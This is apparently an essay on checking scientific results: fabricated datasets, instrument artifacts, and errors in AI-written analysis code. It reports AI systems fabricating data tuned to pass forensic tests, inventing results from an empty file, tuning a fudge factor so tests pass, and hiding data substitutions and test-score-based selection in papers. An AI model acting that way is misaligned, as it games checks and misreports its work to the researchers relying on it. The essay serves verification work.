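In November 2023 the ophthalmologist Giuseppe Giannaccare and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could invent a clinical dataset comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023) reports that one operation came out significantly better (p < 0.001), as the researchers had requested. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes the signs that the data were fake: some patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and measurements before and after surgery were uncorrelated.

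A year later, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025), a group that included Giannaccare, repeated the exercise with GPT-4o. They had it produce 12 datasets and ran 304 tests on them, 103 of which found signs of fabrication. The datasets had the old faults, along with wrongly calculated ages and first visits at weekends. The group then wrote detailed instructions for avoiding such signs and had GPT-4o produce 12 new datasets. Only 14 of 304 tests on these found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

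That is about 25 tests and 1.2 warnings per dataset. If genuine data failed each test 5% of the time, they would also produce about 1.2 warnings. By this count, the improved fakes were no more suspicious than real data might be, although some tests, such as the one for wrong ages, should almost never flag real data.

No comparable count seems to exist for the models of 2026, which are much stronger. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) warns that users can now ask a consumer tool to add realistic noise or unstable device parameters, and keep refining the result. An agent can also run the forensic tests itself and adjust the data until they pass. The tests are still useful for catching careless inventions, such as random numbers in place of a failed download, but passing them is only weak evidence that nobody deliberately faked the data.

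### Going back to the source

Looking for the original data is often easier than analysing the suspect numbers. In one of the runs by Yang and colleagues, the data file had nine column headings and no rows. Claude reported 2,400 rows, gave average vibrations and temperatures, and drew up a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file. Anyone who opened the file would have seen the problem. For data from a public archive, a person can download a few values again and compare them with the reported ones.

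This also helps catch real measurements assigned to the wrong place, which no test of digits or noise will detect. One system that Kuznetsov and colleagues describe looked up western longitudes as negative numbers in a grid that ran from 0 to 360, so for about fourteen months it gave users in the Americas temperatures from near the prime meridian. It also swapped latitude and longitude in species searches for more than two years. When a question about an inland garden returned a deep-sea fish, the language model's answer treated the fish as evidence that the sea was nearby. Anyone who knew the garden could have rejected that answer, but casual reviewers repeatedly missed such errors.

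### The disavowed MIT preprint

Readers of a paper often can't see its data. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, wrote a preprint about 1,018 scientists at an unnamed US company who were given an AI tool for designing materials. With it, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. The Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu called the paper fantastic, and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, was "floored".

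MIT disavowed the paper in *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT Economics, May 16, 2025), saying it had no confidence in the data's provenance, reliability or validity. It kept the details of its review confidential. Dugan and Lahart report in the Wall Street Journal's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Toner-Rodgers told other students the data were real and only the agreement to use them was fake. Corning and 3M, two of the few companies that might fit the description, denied running the experiment or giving him data.

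The first outsider known to have alerted the economists was Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon. The materials scientist Ben Shindel listed further problems in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, though only after MIT's announcement, with the benefit of hindsight. The table combines their objections with an error in one of the preprint's own tables:

| What looked wrong | What a reader had to know |
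|---|---|
| One company with over 1,000 scientists discovering materials as different as alloys and biomaterials | Which companies do such research |
| A tool that worked too well for its supposed date | What machine learning could do at the time |
| A company that kept its success secret | How companies usually behave |
| A single scale of novelty for very different materials | How to compare crystal structures |
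| Clear, significant results almost everywhere | How messy field experiments usually are |
| An estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105, marked as significant at the 1% level | Basic statistics |

The last item is the easiest to check. The estimate is 0.195/0.105 = 1.86 standard errors from zero, so p is about 0.06, not below 0.01. On its own, this would look like a careless mistake. The scale of novelty was a more serious problem, but few economists could have recognized it. Shindel explains that the ways a new alloy differs from known alloys are so unlike the ways a new polymer differs from known polymers that putting both on one scale would take sophisticated adjustments, which the paper didn't mention.

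Anyone with access to earlier drafts could spot some of the warning signs without expertise. Dugan and Lahart found that the scientists worked in 421 teams according to the April 2024 draft but 221 according to the September one. Between the drafts, the reported share of idea generation done by AI fell from more than three quarters to 57%.

Asking the company to confirm the experiment would have been a better test, provided the contact details didn't come from the author. In January 2025, Corning complained about a web domain that combined its name with the word "research", and the UN agency that handled the case found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it.

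Toner-Rodgers first presented the work to about two dozen students and professors, including Acemoglu, in June 2024. By the end of the year he had presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a witness had cited it in testimony to Congress, and *Nature* and the Wall Street Journal had covered it. Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on January 5, 2025, within about two months of the preprint's release. They began to investigate and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February, but the public heard nothing until May. In March Toner-Rodgers presented the work again at a Materials Research Society workshop. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists a Congressional Research Service report from later that month among the documents related to the case.

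## Recognizing when the instrument produced the result

Genuine measurements can mislead too, because a signal may come from the equipment or the sample preparation instead of the thing being studied. Scientists call such a signal an artifact. Tests for invented data don't catch artifacts, because an instrument did record the numbers.

To recognize an artifact, a person has to know how that kind of apparatus and sample usually go wrong. Much of this knowledge is tacit, learned at the bench and seldom written down. The sociologist Harry Collins described an example in 2001. Physicists in Moscow had measured how long a sapphire cylinder keeps vibrating, which matters for gravitational-wave detectors, and for about 20 years no Western group could match their result. The cylinder hangs from a thread, and a poorly chosen or poorly greased thread absorbs the vibration, so anyone who saw only the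 failed measurements could easily have blamed the sapphire. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after working alongside the Russians, one of whom greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose.

### A working list

Allan Franklin, a physicist turned philosopher, collected strategies that experimenters use to show that a result is real, partly by building on the work of the philosopher Ian Hacking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes them. These five are probably the most useful for checking someone else's result:

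| Strategy | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate on something known | A spectrometer shows hydrogen's lines at the right wavelengths | The apparatus may have changed since |
| Look for a signal that has to be there | A sample prepared in oil also shows the oil's own spectrum | The new signal can still be false |
| Intervene and predict the change | Dye injected into a cell shows up under the microscope | It takes access to the apparatus or sample |
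| Eliminate other sources | Scientists ruled out telemetry faults, lightning and dust before they attributed electric discharges to Saturn's rings | Nobody can rule out a source they haven't thought of |
| Use different apparatus | Two microscopes that work on different principles show the same structure | The two may share a faulty part |

### Neutrinos that arrived 60 nanoseconds early

In September 2011 the OPERA experiment reported neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. The neutrinos went from CERN, near Geneva, through 730 km of rock to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that they arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The flight took 2.4 milliseconds, so their speed exceeded that of light by about one part in 40,000. The combined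 uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, which put the result six standard deviations from zero.

A physicist who knew nothing about the apparatus could still find a reason to doubt the result. Supernova 1987A exploded about 168,000 light years away, and its neutrinos reached Earth about three hours before its light. The neutrinos left first, because the light escaped only when the shock wave reached the star's surface. If they had exceeded the speed of light by the fraction OPERA measured, 2.48 × 10⁻⁵, they would have arrived about 168,000 × 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.2 years before the light.

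This comparison isn't decisive, because OPERA's neutrinos had an average energy of 17 GeV and the supernova's only about 10 MeV, 1,700 times less. If the excess speed were proportional to energy, the supernova's neutrinos would have gained about 21 hours on light, which is still too much. If it grew with the square of the energy, they would have gained less than a minute, and nobody would have noticed. But OPERA also compared its own neutrinos at average energies of about 14 and 43 GeV and found similar early arrivals, whereas under a square law the higher-energy ones would have been about nine times as early. So there was good reason to suspect an error, but these comparisons didn't show where it was.

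The main cause was a badly connected cable. A GPS receiver on the surface sent time signals to OPERA's master clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre. The physicists had measured the delay in 2006 and 2007 as 40,996 nanoseconds. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. The loose connection let less light through, so the receiver's slow electronics took longer to reach the level at which they registered a pulse. OPERA's clock therefore ran late, which made every neutrino look early. Anticipating this fault takes some knowledge of such receivers, since most people would expect a bad connection to lose the signal, not delay it by a steady amount.

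A second error came from the clock's oscillator, which ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. This made neutrinos look late by up to 74 nanoseconds, depending on when they arrived in the clock's 0.6-second cycle. Correcting only the cable error would have left the neutrinos about 12 nanoseconds late. With both corrections, they were 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the uncertainty.

OPERA had been careful with calibration, and two national metrology institutes had checked its time link to CERN, but the measurements of the fibre were out of date. In autumn 2011 the physicists repeated the experiment with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, which ruled out a mistake about the shape of the original pulses. The neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early, because the new run used the same clock and cable.

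LVD, another detector in the same laboratory as OPERA, helped to date the fault. Cosmic rays occasionally send a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, almost horizontally through both detectors. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports 306 such muons in about 1,200 days of data. The time differences scattered by 74 nanoseconds, too much for a single muon to be useful, but averaging over 100 muons reduced the uncertainty to about 7 nanoseconds. The averages showed that OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds between August 2008 and December 2011.

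Two checks suggested that the fault was in OPERA's clock rather than LVD's. *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) reports that LVD's three clocks had stayed in step with each other. They shared a master clock, so this comparison couldn't rule out a fault in the master clock, but OPERA's fibre measurement also suggested that OPERA's clock was wrong. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) timed neutrinos from the same beam with another detector and found no early arrival.

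### An oven door and a sulfide

For 17 years, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded strange bursts that astronomers called perytons. They resembled fast radio bursts, which come from distant galaxies, but they appeared in all 13 of the receiver's beams at once. Since the beams point at different patches of sky, the source had to be nearby. In 2015 Emily Petroff and colleagues found that an interference monitor had picked up signals near 2.4 gigahertz, the frequency of microwave ovens, at the same moments as new perytons. Their first tests, in which the ovens ran to the end of their cycle, produced no perytons. Perytons appeared when they opened the door of a running oven while the telescope was pointing in a suitable direction. Astronomers could infer from the data alone that the source was local, but they had to experiment on site to identify it.

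The apparent superconductivity of LK-99 came from an impurity in the sample. In July 2023 a South Korean team announced that this compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature. One piece of evidence was a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C. The chemist Prashant Jain recognized this as the temperature at which copper sulfide, a by-product of the LK-99 recipe, changes structure and its resistance falls steeply. Researchers in Beijing measured copper sulfide and saw a similar drop, and a group in Stuttgart grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity and found them to be insulators.

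### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix powders, heat them and measure the products, while AI models choose recipes and interpret the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of 58 compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. The paper called them novel. Some manual reheating raised the count to 43.

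The evidence was X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays of wavelength λ strongly only at certain angles θ, which depend on the distance d over which the layers repeat:

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

A powder therefore gives a pattern of peaks characteristic of its crystal structure. In Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the whole pattern from a proposed structure and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible.

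Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 materials was new. They found four kinds of error in the 36 products that the A-Lab had classed as full successes, where the target supposedly made up more than half of the sample:

| Error | Products affected |
|---|---|
| A very poor fit, which often missed strong peaks | 18 |
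| A fitted structure that differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence for the predicted order of the atoms, though a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A correctly identified compound that others had already reported | 3 |

Some products had several of these errors, and only one had none.

The most common error is in assigning atoms to sites. The database behind the predictions describes every compound as ordered, with each element on its own sites, because the usual calculations can't handle a site that is three quarters magnesium and one quarter nickel. In real crystals, similar elements often share sites at random.

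Mg₃NiO₄, one of the products that needed manual reheating, shows how a crystallographer can tell the difference. In the predicted structure, layers whose metal atoms are all magnesium alternate with layers where half are nickel, and the pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms. The A-Lab's X-rays had a wavelength of about 1.54 ångströms, so sin θ = 1.54/(2 × 4.20) = 0.183 and there should be a peak at 2θ = 21.1° (crystallographers plot twice the angle). If the metals are mixed at random, all layers are alike on average, so reflections from neighbouring layers, which are half a wavelength out of step at this angle, cancel and produce no peak. The A-Lab's pattern had no peak at 21.1°.

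The repeat distance also fits an ordinary random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists had studied for years. Magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and nickel oxide every 4.172, and the repeat distance of a mixture falls between the two in proportion to its composition. Three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide gives 4.203, which is the value in the A-Lab's own structure file.

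Other cases required knowledge of common impurities. The A-Lab's fit for the supposed K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ left some peaks unexplained, and all of them belonged to chromium oxide, which often forms when chemists make chromium compounds at high temperature. A known compound without chromium explained the rest of the pattern.

Sometimes the measurement could not have settled the question. X-rays scatter from electrons. Tin has 50 and antimony has 51, so X-ray diffraction can hardly show whether the two elements are ordered or randomly mixed in a crystal. In another compound, ordering would have produced a new peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°.

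The A-Lab's refinement program was designed to minimize the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. Leeman and colleagues explain that this mismatch is a poor guide to whether a structure is correct, because a small missing peak can refute the structure but barely change the mismatch, while slightly wrong peak shapes can increase it without mattering much. They also object that a good fit for the target compound isn't enough when known compounds might fit just as well.

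### The reply and the dispute in 2026

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided further data and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that they had meant materials "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues list in their table of errors. The paper now reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, and its title ends with "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

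The correction gives up the claim of dozens of new materials, but how many targets the A-Lab made is still in dispute. Leeman and colleagues accept three of the 58, and others had already reported all three. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product is a partly disordered version with the same composition and basic structure, and they say that in all 36 cases a fit is satisfactory only if it includes the target. That criterion is reasonable for testing whether a robot can follow a recipe, but not for testing the predictions. Order affects magnetism, conductivity and catalysis, so a partly disordered product might lack the properties someone wanted from the predicted material.

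A newer experiment shows how much the definition matters. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting metals together. Only three clearly formed an ordered structure that a database had predicted and were also new. Three more formed such a structure but were already known, or closely related to something known. Ten others formed disordered versions. So the success rate could be 3 of 34 or as high as 16 of 34. (These were mostly alloys, while the A-Lab made oxides and phosphates, so the rates aren't directly comparable.)

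Di Gianluca and colleagues also found it hard to establish that a compound was new. They had screened out known compounds mainly by using the databases' own labels, and only a later literature search showed that other chemists had already reported three of their products. One database listed one of these as "theoretical", although a standard catalogue of measured crystals contained it. There is a quick way to get some warning of disorder. A model that predicts it from the chemical formula alone gave most of the ten disordered products a probability of disorder above 0.5, and gave the three new compounds 0.2 or less.

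### What processed data can still show

Leeman and colleagues worked without the samples or the original data files. They traced the curves from the published plots and reconstructed each measured pattern by adding the A-Lab's fit to the plotted difference between fit and measurement. They didn't know the instrument's settings, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. Even so, they could see unexplained peaks, find structure files that contradicted the paper, and test whether known compounds fit the patterns equally well.

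Some of these signs take less expertise to spot. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical patterns. Anyone could have noticed this by overlaying the plots, although it takes a chemist to know that identical patterns point to variants of one structure.

A constant fault like OPERA's is much harder to find in processed data. A delay of 73 nanoseconds shifts every arrival by the same amount, so it changes neither the number of events nor the shape of their distribution. An outsider with the full list of arrival times would have seen nothing wrong. An outsider who also had the calibration dates could have asked why nobody had measured the fibre since 2007. The clock's jitter was another clue, because it was nearly twice as large before the repair as after.

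An automated laboratory therefore has to record what a person at the bench might have noticed. For a laboratory like the A-Lab, a reasonable minimum would be:

- the unprocessed detector readings, with the scan range and all instrument settings
- dated calibrations, including regular runs of a known compound and an empty sample holder
- each sample's history, from the batch and weight of the powders to the measured furnace temperature and the sample that was in the holder before it
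- every manual intervention, such as cleaning a holder or restarting a robot
- every structure that the software tried to fit, including the rejected ones

These records are easy to keep, but they help only if someone knows which entries are worrying, and people who never use the apparatus have little chance to learn that. The laboratory should also keep some of each product. The A-Lab makes several grams at a time, enough for another group to measure the composition directly or to repeat the scan from a lower angle.

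## Reading and probing the analysis code

A program has to clean, merge and analyse raw readings before they become a result, and an AI agent now often writes that program. Most scientists seem to check such code mainly by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 506 researchers' accounts, from summer 2025, of a recent task they had done with an AI tool. To judge the result, 53% said they ran the code and 19% that they read it. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% a review by another person, though they may have done more than they wrote down. Researchers who reported more kinds of check were no more confident in their judgment than those who reported fewer.

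Analysis code can run without crashing and still contain serious errors. Reading every line is often impractical, because an agent can write thousands of lines in minutes, while validating them can take days or weeks, as Barnes (2026) points out in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*. A scientist who isn't a programmer can still catch many errors by checking a few places in the code in a fixed order.

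It helps to write down beforehand, in plain words, the steps the analysis should have. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the code with expectations like these. The agent can point out the lines that carry out each step, and a step without any lines needs an explanation.

### Where the data enter

The place to start is the line that loads the data, along with whatever the program does if loading fails. In this invented Python example, the program tries to read a file of patients:

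```python
def load(path):
    try:
        return pd.read_csv(path)
    except Exception:
        rng = np.random.default_rng(42)
        dose = rng.uniform(0, 10, 200)
        return pd.DataFrame({"dose": dose,
                             "response": 50 + 2*dose + rng.normal(0, 10, 200)})

data = load("trial_data.csv")
print("Patients:", len(data))
print("Correlation:", round(data["dose"].corr(data["response"]), 2))
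```

If the program can't read the file, perhaps because someone misspelled its name, the lines after `except` generate fake data for 200 patients whose response rises by 2 points per unit of dose. The program then prints a correlation of about 0.5 without any warning. The random seed is fixed at 42, so every rerun gives the same result, which makes it look reproducible.

Someone who can't read Python can search the code for words like `except`, `random`, `dummy`, `mock` and `placeholder`. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that agents may insert made-up inputs or dummy functions just to pass a test. An even simpler check is to rename the data file and run the program again. The program should stop with an error. If it still prints a result, the numbers came from somewhere else.

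Database queries can fail less visibly. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a sample catalogue whose documentation gives the wrong name for a filter. The catalogue ignores the misnamed filter and returns a normal-looking count of the wrong samples. Rerunning the query without the filter exposes the error, because the count stays the same.

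When a query wrongly returns nothing, agents rarely recover. In *SilentProbe* (2026), 94 of 192 test runs ended with an empty response. The agents tried another search term in only 11 of these and never found one that worked. In 41% of cases, silent failures led agents to report falsely that nothing existed, and in 12% they led agents to invent a figure. A good control is a query for something known to be in the database.

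### Numbers without a source

Numbers typed into the code are the next thing to check. Some belong there, such as a conversion factor, but others replace values the program should calculate, such as a sample size left over from an earlier version or, at worst, the result itself (`accuracy = 0.94`). Deleting half the input rows usually exposes these, because a calculated number would change.

A number is harder to judge if the agent tuned it to improve the result. *Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes such a case. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Anthropic's agent Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program, CLASS-PT, supplied the reference values for testing. Near the end, two of the nine predicted curves were still off by 1–2%. The agent multiplied one term by an adjustable factor, tried values between 0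 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent saved the change as a fix.

Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether the agent had copied it from CLASS-PT. α had no derivation, and CLASS-PT contained no such number. Setting α to zero pushed errors above 1%, which showed that it was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies. The motions of galaxies blur this pattern by an amount that depends on the angle to our line of sight, but one part of the agent's calculation blurred it equally in all directions. A three-line change fixed this 50 minutes after the agent had added α, and all nine curves then passed without a tuned number.

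The project had a written rule against fudge factors from the start, but the agent treated α as an ordinary free parameter. Tests with other cosmological settings existed, but they didn't catch the problem. Nguyen argues that α would have given wrong predictions at those settings, because the agent had tuned it to only one setting. The theory's legitimate free parameters each stand for a specific physical effect. Asking what a tuned number stands for takes knowledge of the theory and hardly any programming.

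The same directional effect had caused a longer delay earlier, when the agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that couldn't represent it. A general request to reconsider the design didn't help, but naming the effect did. This evidence comes from one project with one supervisor, and the agent solved 10 of the 15 documented problems alone.

### Lost and duplicated rows

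Filters and merges can change a result even if every formula is right. The easiest way to check them is to print the number of rows after each step and explain every change.

A common filter in Python, `dropna()`, removes every row that has a blank in any column, including columns the analysis doesn't use. If a table has 20 columns and each is blank for a random 5% of patients, 36% of the patients remain (0.95²⁰). If sicker patients miss more appointments, the patients who remain are also healthier than those removed.

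Merges can add rows, as in the blood-tube example. Suppose a merge duplicates every patient. The average doesn't change, but the program counts each patient twice, so the standard error shrinks by a factor of √2. An effect 1.5 standard errors from zero (p = 0.13) is now 2.1 standard errors away (p = 0.03).

Such faults often arise where two correct pieces of code interact. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of failures in an agent system outside science and reports that the longest-lasting ones arose between simple parts that each worked. Thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new failures, though they stopped 87% from recurring.

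### Data leakage and the headline figure

If the result is a model's score, the next step is to check for data leakage, which is common in published research. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) cites a review by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines.

One form of leakage occurs when the same person appears in both the training and the test data. Suppose each patient gave three blood samples and the program puts a random 20% of the samples in the test set. For any test sample, the patient's other two samples are both in the test set only about 4% of the time (0.2²), so about 96% of test samples come from a patient the model has trained on. The model can then score well by recognizing patients instead of their disease. Splitting the data by patient prevents this. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz,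 2026) describes an R package that makes such splits and audits finished models for leakage.

Leakage can also happen before the data are split. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, gives an example in which 50 people have random class labels and 5,000 random measurements each. An analyst picks the 100 measurements that best match the labels across all 50 people, then tests a model by repeatedly training it on some people and predicting the labels of the others. The estimated error is 3%, but the true error is 50% because the labels are random. In the code, any step that learns from the data, such as choosing variables or filling in missing values, should therefore come after the split and use only the training part. Another useful check is whether each column's value would have been available at the time of the prediction.

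A reader can start at the line that calculates the headline figure and work backwards to see which column it uses, which group it subtracts from which, and whether a score comes from the training or the test data. The code should also use the method the paper names. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a case in which a training run hit its time limit after 1% of the steps, and the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one.

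The figure may also be out of date. In Barnes's example, an agent changes the script for step 2 of an analysis without telling anyone, and the result of step 8 is still based on the old version. Deleting all intermediate files and rerunning the analysis from the raw data would reveal this.

### Probing without reading

One can also test a program by giving it data with a known answer. The simplest test uses a file small enough to analyze by hand, and one researcher in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues made two such files.

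A checker can test whether a program finds effects that aren't there by shuffling the "treated" and "untreated" labels in the raw file, or replacing the outcomes with random numbers, and running it again. About one in 20 such runs should be significant at the usual 5% level. Four or more in 20 would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

With a predictive model, shuffling the labels should reduce the score to chance. In the textbook example the error would stay near 3%, which exposes the leak. If patients have several rows each, all of a patient's rows need the same new label, because shuffling row by row would hide a leak between rows from the same patient. Shuffling doesn't catch a column that someone filled in after the outcome, such as the relapse form in the earlier example. It also breaks the link between that column and the label, so the score drops to chance just as it would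 without a leak.

A program that never finds an effect would pass these tests, so it makes sense to plant one as well. A checker can shuffle the labels, then add 5 points to the outcome of everyone now labelled "treated". With 200 people per group and a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1, so the program should usually report an effect between 3 and 7. A result near −5 means it subtracts the groups the wrong way round, and one near 2.5 could mean it has matched half the patients to the wrong records.

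These probes can't show whether the analysis suits the real data. If the treated patients were younger, shuffling the treatment labels removes that age difference along with the effect. Simulations need different probes, based on the physics. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes AI-assisted simulations that ran without errors but showed a false depletion, because the transport equations didn't conserve the quantity being transported. The natural test is to add up that quantity at each step and check that the total is conserved.

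Agents usually write automated tests along with the code, and one can probe those too. Barnes suggests breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a `<` to a `>`, and checking that at least one test fails. Some changes are harmless, but if most of them cause no test to fail, passing the tests is weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Testing the agent along with its code

An agent that chooses its own analysis may find an effect in almost any dataset. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with the real values and 100 times with every column shuffled separately, which destroys all relations between columns. The researchers also made changes that shouldn't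 affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or telling the agent which answer to expect.

A dataset passes their "Yes check" if the average answer on the real data is significantly above 50. It passes the "Overlap check" if the answers on real and shuffled data overlap by less than 0.2, where 0 means completely separate and 1 means identical. Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. The table shows some of each:

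| Question | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do attractive instructors get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Do people prepare less for hurricanes with feminine names? | 21 | 28 | 0.55 |
| Does children's reliance on social cues vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 |

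In the five datasets that failed both checks, the agent's average answer was no, so it usually didn't mislead users. But for every dataset at least one run produced a yes, and a user who ran the agent only once could have got that answer. Rewolinski and colleagues treat the school question as a case where the agent's yes may not come from the data. That seems too harsh, since the average answer on shuffled data was only 17. The real and shuffled answers overlapped mostly because the answers on the real data varied so much, with a standard deviation of 20.

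Some answers on shuffled data were plainly wrong. The agent gave an 80 to the claim that having children reduces extramarital affairs, and cited p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 as support. In other runs it tried several tests and based its answer on the most significant one. Asking a second agent to estimate a conclusion's stability didn't help much, because its estimates correlated with actual stability at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

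The researchers also planted effects that explained 0%, 1% or 10% of the variation in the outcome. As the effects grew, the answers generally became more positive and overlapped less with those on shuffled data. For 8 of the 11 datasets, 5 to 10 runs were enough to classify the result reliably, which is practical for an important conclusion. However, an agent that makes the same mistake every time on real data would still pass this check.

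### What the finished paper leaves out

A reader who has only the paper can't do many of these checks. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. They invented a classification task that the underlying models couldn't have seen and secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. No model can predict random flips, so a legitimate score could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, respectively.

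The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in 4 of 20 runs. It and the other system had sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data they had made themselves, and some of the papers didn't mention this. Neither system had trained on the test data.

Both systems also let test scores influence which experiment they reported. Luo and colleagues showed each system five experiments with the test scores reversed, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment 49% of the time, but never chose it when the scores were in their original order. Choosing experiments by their test scores inflates the reported score even if no model trains on the test data.

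They then had an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for four faults: leakage, selective reporting, and poor choices of benchmark or of metric. For each fault it reviewed 200 projects, half of which had it:

| What the reviewer saw | Faults caught | False alarms | Correct overall | Correct on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper only | 47.0% | 44.3% | 51.4% | 45.5% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78.3% | 30.0% | 74.0% | 80.0% |

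With only the paper, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped a lot, but a flag still multiplied the odds of a fault by only 2.6 (78.3/30.0). If 20% of projects had the fault, about 60% of the flagged projects would not have it. These results are for a 2025 AI model, not a human reviewer. Luo and colleagues also inserted the leakage by hand and altered the logs to match, so the rates could differ for leakage that occurs naturally.

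They recommend that journals require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The logs need to be raw, because an agent's summary can hide a failure. Trehan and Chopra found that their system overlooked clear failures when it judged experiments from the agent's report files instead of the original output.

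## Recomputing the result by a different method

One can also test a result without reading any code, by computing the same quantity another way and comparing the answers. This usually takes longer than the earlier checks and can't catch an error that both methods share, but it catches most errors that only one method has.

Suppose an agent has to evaluate an integral that appears in the formula for the energy of heat radiation:

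$$I = \int_0^\infty \frac{x^3}{e^x-1}\,dx$$

Numerical integration gives 6.494. For a second method, write 1/(eˣ − 1) as e⁻ˣ + e⁻²ˣ + e⁻³ˣ + …. The integral of x³e⁻ⁿˣ is 6/n⁴, so

$$I = 6\left(1+\frac{1}{16}+\frac{1}{81}+\cdots\right) = 6.494$$

The first term is within 8% of the answer, and the sum of the first three is within 1%. If the agent had stopped the numerical integration at x = 5, it would have reported 4.90. The first term alone would have shown that this was too low, because the later terms only add to it.

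But both methods start from the same integrand. For neutrinos, which obey different statistics from light, the denominator is eˣ + 1 and the integral is 5.682. An agent that used the formula for light by mistake would get 6.494 from both methods, and agreement to ten decimals would not reveal the error. For light, an experiment can test the integrand. The integral determines how much power a perfectly black surface radiates at a given temperature, so a plus sign in the denominator would make the prediction 12.5% lower than the measured power.

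### What the two methods share

Before trusting an agreement, it helps to list everything the two methods have in common:

| What both methods use | An error that would survive agreement |
|---|---|
| The data | A faulty merge that duplicated patients |
| The model and its assumptions | The wrong sign in the integrand |
| A software library | A function that silently drops incomplete rows |
| Instruments and calibrations | The loose cable in both of OPERA's runs |
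| The wording of the task | A question about "trading volume" that doesn't say whether to count shares or dollars |
| The first answer | A mistake that the second analyst copied, or stopped looking for once the numbers matched |

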